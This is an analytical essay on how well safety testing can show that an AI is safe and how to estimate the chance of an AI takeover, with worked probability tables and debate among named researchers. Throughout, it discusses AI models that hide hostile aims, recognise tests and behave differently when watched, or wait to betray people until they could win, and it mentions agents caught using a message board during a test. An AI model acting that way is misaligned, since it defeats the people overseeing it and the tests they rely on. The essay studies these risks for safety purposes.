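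Astronomers met this problem twice, in cases that looked much alike until they were resolved. In the 1840s Uranus was not moving as Newton's laws predicted. The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier attributed this to an unseen planet, and observers found Neptune in 1846. He later proposed another unseen planet to explain why Mercury's orbit also differed slightly from the predictions, but nobody ever found it. Einstein showed in 1915 that the error was in Newton's theory of gravity.

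When a model passes a safety test, researchers may conclude that their training worked. That conclusion assumes that the model did not recognise the test, that the test measures the behaviour that matters, and that the model will face similar situations in use. Researchers can check some of these assumptions by varying one part of the test at a time, but they can't vary whether the model is able to take over the world.

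Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement uses a story to show how hard this could make a regulator's job. Aliens promise Earth great wealth if it completes an interstellar delivery, and threaten to destroy it if the delivery fails. Scientists who know only Newton's laws want to go ahead, and they have an enormous record of correct predictions. The regulator has to refuse because of a tiny error in their prediction of Mercury's orbit. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a real regulator could tell that refusing was right, which is partly why they want humanity to back away from superintelligence altogether.

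### Would more trials help?

In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), the physicist Alvin Weinberg used "trans-science" for questions that people can ask in scientific terms but that science cannot answer. One of his examples was whether a very small dose of radiation raises the mutation rate in mice by half a percent. Testing this directly with 95% confidence would take about eight billion mice. Another example was the chance of a rare, catastrophic accident at a nuclear reactor.

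Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA found a similar limit for software that controls aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), they considered programs that may fail only about once in a billion hours. The calculation behind such limits is the one applied earlier to 100 contained incidents. After *n* independent trials with no failures, the highest failure rate that would still leave a 5% chance of such a record is about 3/*n*. Statisticians use this as a 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

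| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion |

If each trial is an hour of flight, the last row would take one computer about 340,000 years.

Butler and Finelli also argued that engineers can't avoid lengthy testing by having separate teams write several versions of a program and using the majority output. Two versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours would fail together only once in ten billion hours if their failures were independent. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases, and proving that the versions fail independently takes about as much testing as the whole system would. The same problem applies to any AI safety plan that multiplies the failure rates of several safeguards.

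AI developers can run far more trials than aircraft engineers can. OpenAI simulated about 54,000 tasks for GPT-6 Astra. If a model completed that many independent tasks without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate would be about 1 in 18,000, but this bound would apply only to that model. In an estimate of how often a company's training produces a model with hostile aims, each model counts as only one trial. Thirty separately trained models, all known to be safe, would give an upper bound of 10% on that rate.

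The bound also applies only while the conditions stay the same. Suppose a model passes 300 tests, so its failure rate is probably below 1%. If its chance of failing is ten times higher in real use, the bound becomes 10%, and if it is a hundred times higher, there is no useful bound. We can't determine from the 300 tests how much higher it is. In the extreme case, a model that betrays people only when it would win is certain to pass all 300 tests and then betray people the first time it could win.

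This makes takeover harder to test than Weinberg's question. Testing eight billion mice would have answered his question, because each mouse would have been the right kind of trial, but however many tests we run on AIs that can't take over, none of them is a trial of an AI that can.

### How much is a clean test worth?

A clean test may still be some evidence about what a model wants now. Suppose that, before testing, we think there is a 20% chance that a model is hiding hostile aims. An aligned model would pass the test 99% of the time. The value of the test then depends on how often a hostile model would pass. These numbers are purely illustrative:

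| Chance that a hostile model passes | Chance of hostile aims after a pass | Chance of hostile aims after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7% | 95% |
| 90% | 18.5% | 71% |
| 99% | 20% | 20% |

The 18.5% can be worked out from a hypothetical group of 1,000 models, 200 hostile and 800 aligned. If 180 of the hostile models and 792 of the aligned ones pass, then 180 of the 972 models that pass are hostile.

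The result depends mostly on the first column, and nobody knows that figure for advanced models. Evaluation awareness would raise it. Researchers can estimate it by training some models to hide hostile aims and giving them to testers who don't know which models these are. However, a model that learned to hide its aims on its own might be harder to catch than one trained to do so.

Repeating the test does not always help. If a hostile model had an independent 90% chance of passing each time, ten clean tests would lower our estimate of the chance that a model is hostile from 20% to about 9%. But if a hostile model passes because it has learned to recognize this kind of test, it will pass all ten, and we will learn little from the other nine.

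The middle row also answers part of the complaint by Barnett and colleagues that it is unfair to treat bad behaviour as evidence of alien drives while giving almost no credit for good behaviour. Doing so can be consistent, because when hostile models usually pass, a pass barely changes the estimate while a failure changes it a great deal. But proponents also have to count the trials. In 10,000 such tests, even an aligned model would fail about 100 times. Six alarming cases picked from many millions of conversations are weak evidence unless we know how often an aligned model would behave the same way.

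The last row limits what both sides can claim. Anyone who says that passing a test should not reassure us at all also has to accept that failing it should not worry us. A LessWrong commenter similarly argued that if MIRI's writers became more confident as language models improved, some other result would have made them less confident, so their theory was open to evidence all along.

### Three reasons why an AI might cause no trouble

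The same reasoning applies if no warnings come. A LessWrong reviewer of Yudkowsky and Soares's book imagined an AI slightly weaker than humanity that has never shown any intent to harm people. There are three possible explanations. The AI may be safe, through luck or good design, and its successor will be too. It may be waiting for a better moment. Or it may be harmless now but develop hostile aims when its makers improve it a little. The reviewer thinks Yudkowsky and Soares give weight only to the last two.

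Suppose each explanation has the starting probability shown in the table. An AI with no hostile aims would stay quiet 99% of the time, and one that was waiting would stay quiet 30% of the time.

| Explanation | Before the quiet period | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, and its successor will be too | 50% | 58% |
| Waiting for a better moment | 20% | 7% |
| Safe now, but hostile after improvement | 30% | 35% |

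The quiet period makes it much less likely that the AI is waiting. It doesn't help researchers choose between the other two explanations, because both predict that an AI at this level will cause no trouble. Their odds stay at five to three, and the total chance that the AI or its successor is dangerous falls only from 50% to 42%. Researchers could learn more by checking whether earlier models developed new aims as they improved. That would not help if new aims appear only when an AI can win, because no earlier model would have developed them.

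The reviewer was more hopeful about an AI that had a real chance of winning a war against humanity and didn't start one. Such an AI would be fairly likely to be safe, since a hostile AI might not wait until it was certain to win. But the reviewer admitted that people get this strong evidence only once the AI might win, which is a bad position to be in.

We can roughly estimate the risk of getting this signal. Suppose again that there is a 20% chance that an AI is hostile. A hostile AI has a 50% chance of attacking, and an attack has a 40% chance of succeeding. An aligned AI never attacks. If the AI doesn't attack, the chance that it is hostile falls from 20% to about 11%. To learn this, people would have accepted a 4% chance of losing everything.

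## Combining the four parts into one estimate

The 4% risk in that example comes from multiplying probabilities of 20%, 50% and 40%. We can combine the probabilities of the four claims in the same way, but all four could be true without leading to a catastrophe. The AI might still be harmless, because ordinary training may not produce AIs that scheme. The transfer claim is about what developers know, so it is clearer to account for this kind of luck in a separate step.

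| Step | What it requires |
|---|---|
| T (threshold) | AI will gain a decisive strategic advantage if developers keep going |
| W (warning) | Nothing makes them stop first |
| L (transfer) | What they have learned is not enough to make the try safe |
| M (misalignment) | The AI does have the wrong goals, and uses its advantage against people |
| I (irreversibility) | People never regain control |

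The probability of a catastrophe by this route is then:

P(T) × P(W | T) × P(L | T, W) × P(M | T, W, L) × P(I | T, W, L, M)

The bar means "given". For example, P(L | T, W) is the chance that the lessons fall short in a world where AI is about to gain the advantage and nobody has stopped. W is narrower than the warning claim, which also covers responses that improve the odds without stopping anyone. If a warning leads only to an extra year of research, the benefit is counted as a lower P(L | T, W).

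T and I describe the stakes, so someone could be certain of both and still expect the attempt to succeed. This is why Christiano could concede most of T and I in 2022 without accepting the bleak conclusion. L describes how well prepared people will be, and W is the chance that they make the attempt at all.

### A pessimist and an optimist

The table below gives invented numbers for two people. The last two columns show each person's total if they replace one of their figures with the other person's.

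| Step | Pessimist | Optimist | Pessimist's total after borrowing | Optimist's total after borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 95% | 80% | 62% | 3.2% |
| W | 90% | 70% | 57% | 3.5% |
| L | 95% | 30% | 23% | 8.5% |
| M | 95% | 20% | 15% | 12.8% |
| I | 95% | 80% | 62% | 3.2% |
| **Total** | **73%** | **2.7%** | | |

The pessimist's total is about 27 times the optimist's. L and M together account for a factor of 15, and the other three steps together for less than 2. If the optimist used the pessimist's values for L and M, the optimist's total would rise to 40%. If the pessimist used the optimist's values, the pessimist's total would fall to 5%. Arguing about whether a takeover could be undone would therefore do little to narrow their disagreement.

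That result depends on the numbers, which I chose to resemble the views of critics like Christiano and Marks, who accept that there will be critical tries. A critic who thought defenders could always keep up with AI would put T very low, so no discovery about safety training would change their total much.

People who agree on a total can also disagree about the probabilities behind it. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use a formula with two routes to doom: an AI that takes over is either misaligned from the start, or starts out aligned but later goes wrong and can't be corrected. If every step has a probability of 50%, the total is 19%. If advanced AI is certain to arrive, with a 30% chance of taking over, a 30% chance of being misaligned and a 50% chance of being uncorrectable, the total is 20%. But initially aligned AI accounts for a third of the risk in the first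 case and more than half in the second, so the two cases call for different research. Growiec and Prettner knew of no survey that had asked experts for the probabilities of the individual steps.

### How the steps affect one another

A warning that people heed gives researchers more time to study weaker systems, so W and L tend to go together. Suppose there is an even chance that governments will take warnings seriously. If they do, there is a 20% chance that developers go ahead anyway. Governments would also pay for research, so the chance that the lessons fall short is 30%. If governments don't take warnings seriously, developers certainly go ahead, and there is a 90% chance that the lessons fall short.

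The probability that W and L both hold is 48%. Averaged over both cases, each has a probability of 60%, but multiplying those averages gives only 36%, which is too low because W and L are not independent. Developers go ahead mostly in worlds where nobody paid for the research, so if they go ahead, the chance that the lessons fall short is 80%, and 60% × 80% gives 48%.

Better transfer also makes warnings easier to interpret. If researchers had been able to trace the attack on Hugging Face to a particular goal inside the model, and show that stronger models would share that goal, officials would have found it harder to dismiss the attack as a badly run test.

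Some links between the parts raise the risk. Training that removes visible misbehaviour from weak models also removes incidents that might have frightened a government. Companies that trust their models more will probably give them more control, which brings the threshold closer. Grossi (2025) warns in *What are the odds?* about the limits of "linear" models of AI risk, and a single chain of steps does hide this feedback. The formula is still correct, but anyone using it has to consider the feedback at every step.

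### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He listed six stages Trump would have to pass and gave him at best a 50% chance at each. By late March Trump had passed four, and prediction markets gave him a 75% chance of winning the nomination. Silver's method would have given 25%.

Yudkowsky, in *The multiple stage fallacy*, treats this as an example of a general mistake, in which someone splits an outcome into many stages, multiplies their probabilities and gets a number that is far too low. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry on an explanatory website that Yudkowsky wrote for, gives several causes:

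- Forecasters judge the later stages by their present picture of the world. If Trump had already won four stages, that picture must have been wrong, but it is hard to change your mind enough about something you are only imagining.
- Some stages turn out to be optional. Silver's last stage was a fight at the party convention, which never took place because Trump already had enough delegates.
- People avoid extreme probabilities, so every added stage lowers the product. A sceptic will be tempted to add more.

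These problems all apply to the five-step chain. Someone who assigns 50% to each step gets a total of 3%, and someone who assigns 80% gets 33%. To reach a total of 95%, they would need to be about 99% sure of each step. Anyone who thinks it is arrogant to be 99% sure of anything has therefore ruled out Yudkowsky's conclusion before looking at any evidence about AI.

The best-known estimate of this kind is Carlsmith's. According to *Power seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary of his 2021 report, he multiplied the probabilities of several steps and got roughly a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070. A year later he raised this to more than 10%. Soares praised the report's reasoning in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* but thought 5% was much too low.

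The multiplication rule is correct, and the errors are all in the numbers people put into it, so Yudkowsky goes too far when he advises never reasoning this way. Carlsmith has replied that refusing to split a claim can hide how many things must be true at once. He also restated his own argument with fewer premises, as a check.

Anyone can make a similar check by merging two steps and estimating them as one. The optimist in the table gave 30% for L and 20% for M, which implies a 6% chance that a critical try fails. If they were asked for that chance directly and said 20%, their total would rise from 2.7% to 9%, and they would have to decide which answer they believed.

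The later steps are also easier to estimate if we picture the situation in which they would happen. Suppose a company reaches the threshold after finding and fixing three serious problems in its models. This record suggests that the company can repair problems, but it also failed three times to prevent them, and a critical try requires prevention.

### Several routes to failure

It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and get an estimate that is too high. On one LessWrong commenter's reading of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, people have to overcome three obstacles, and failing at any of them is fatal. Someone who gives people a 50% chance at each obstacle gets a 12.5% chance of survival, or an 87.5% chance of doom. The same person, answering 50% to everything in the five-step chain, got a 3% chance of doom. Answering 50% every time adds no information about AI, so the difference between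 the two totals comes entirely from which list the person was given.

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* makes the point that when an argument lists many ways for something to happen, their combined probability depends on how they are related. Suppose someone lists ten routes to disaster and gives each a 10% chance. If no two routes can happen together, disaster is certain. If the routes are independent, the probability of disaster is 65%. If all ten describe the same danger in different words, it is 10%.

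A forecaster who tries to fit every danger into one chain will miss some of them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) splits the total risk into permanent disasters that come with a specified civilisation-scale catastrophe and those that come without one, such as people gradually and permanently losing power. The second kind can happen without a critical try.

A 5% chance of such a gradual loss in worlds that escape the five-step chain would raise the pessimist's total from 73% to 75% and the optimist's from 2.7% to 7.6%. The optimist therefore has more reason than the pessimist to worry about what the no-retries thesis leaves out. Someone could reject the thesis completely and still think AI is very dangerous.

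*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) instead describes four ways people might survive: AI stops improving for technical reasons, people choose to stop improving it, powerful AIs turn out to have acceptable goals, or people can reliably detect and disable the ones that don't. Doom requires all four to fail, so its probability is again a product.

The philosopher Leonard Dung points out that each approach errs in a predictable direction. A list of survival stories may leave some out, such as a world with many superhuman AIs, some of them hostile, in which none can take over because the others might stop it. Such omissions make doom look too likely, so Dung treats the estimate from this approach as an upper bound. An argument for doom may leave out other routes to doom, which makes doom look too unlikely, so he treats that estimate as a lower bound. He recommends using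 both approaches. If someone's lower bound comes out above their upper bound, at least one of their estimates is wrong.

These bounds hold only if the forecaster has judged the listed steps correctly. The five-step chain gives a lower bound on the total risk from AI because it covers only one route. But a pessimist who overlooks a reason AIs might turn out harmless, and so puts M at 95%, can still get a total that is too high.

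### More than one critical try

The chain also ends after a single try, whereas Kokotajlo expects several. In the thread under *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, he guesses that a single critical try would fail about a third of the time if people had only the usual optimism about their own projects to contend with. Two independent tries would then take the risk above one half:

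1 − (2/3 × 2/3) = 5/9, or about 56%

With three tries the risk would be 70%, and with five it would be 87%. As Kokotajlo says, these figures hold only if the tries are independent. If one hidden flaw decided the outcome of both tries, the risk would stay at a third. Success at the first try might also make the second safer, because developers would have an aligned AI to help them. But the second AI would be more capable, and it might be easier for the first AI to make its successor smart than to make it safe.

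Kokotajlo then adds the poor understanding of how AI works, the secrecy of AI companies and, above all, the race between them. These factors bring his estimated chance of failure to 80% or 90%. His overall probability of doom is lower because people might agree on good international rules first.

In Marks's picture, every level of capability carries some risk, and the rounds continue until there is a catastrophe or people hand control to AIs that will manage the situation properly from then on. For example, if four successive levels carried risks of 1%, 3%, 10% and 20%, the total risk would be about 31%. If preparation halved the risk at each level, the total would be about 16%.

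This is the same arithmetic as Kokotajlo's, so they disagree about the size of the risks, how much preparation lowers them and how many rounds there will be. One commenter in the thread thought there could be very many rounds. AIs will probably go on building better AIs long after people have stopped taking part, and it is much easier to build one AI that cares about people than to ensure that all its successors do.

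### Making a try less "first" or less "critical"

Kokotajlo's two remedies weaken different claims. One of them, large and realistic tests, weakens the transfer claim by making a try less "first". A former aerospace engineer in the thread gave the example of cubesats, very small satellites built from standard parts. Until about 2009, roughly half never made contact after launch or went silent within days. The failure rate later fell to around 20%. The engineer thought this was mostly because a few serious companies were launching many copies of the same design, and because beginners could buy parts that had already flown. A team's first satellite was therefore no longer the first flight for most of its components. Alignment is harder to practise this way because an AI, unlike a satellite part, can behave differently when it is in a test.

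Monitoring and backups make a try less "critical". They weaken the threshold claim if they would defeat a takeover attempt, and the irreversibility claim if they would let people recover from a takeover. Paying AIs to cooperate affects the misalignment step instead, because it gives an AI with the wrong goals less reason to act on them.

A 2025 essay on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog recommends something similar and calls it "putting up bumpers", after the barriers that keep bowling balls out of the gutter. Developers would build many "largely-independent" defences to catch a misaligned model early and correct it. Independence matters because extra defences, like separately written versions of aircraft software, add little if they all fail on the same cases.

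Either remedy could help a great deal. In Kokotajlo's example of two tries, halving each try's chance of failure lowers the total risk from 56% to 31%. Making one of the two failures survivable instead lowers it to 33%.

Neither remedy does much about the warning claim. Someone in the thread asked whether better tools for reading a model's internal workings would help. One participant replied that they could turn a critical failure into an ordinary one by catching it in time. Another answered that the company would then carry on to keep a competitor from catching up, and would fail later instead. OpenAI's staff did something like this on 27 June 2026, when they caught their agents using the message board and let the test continue.
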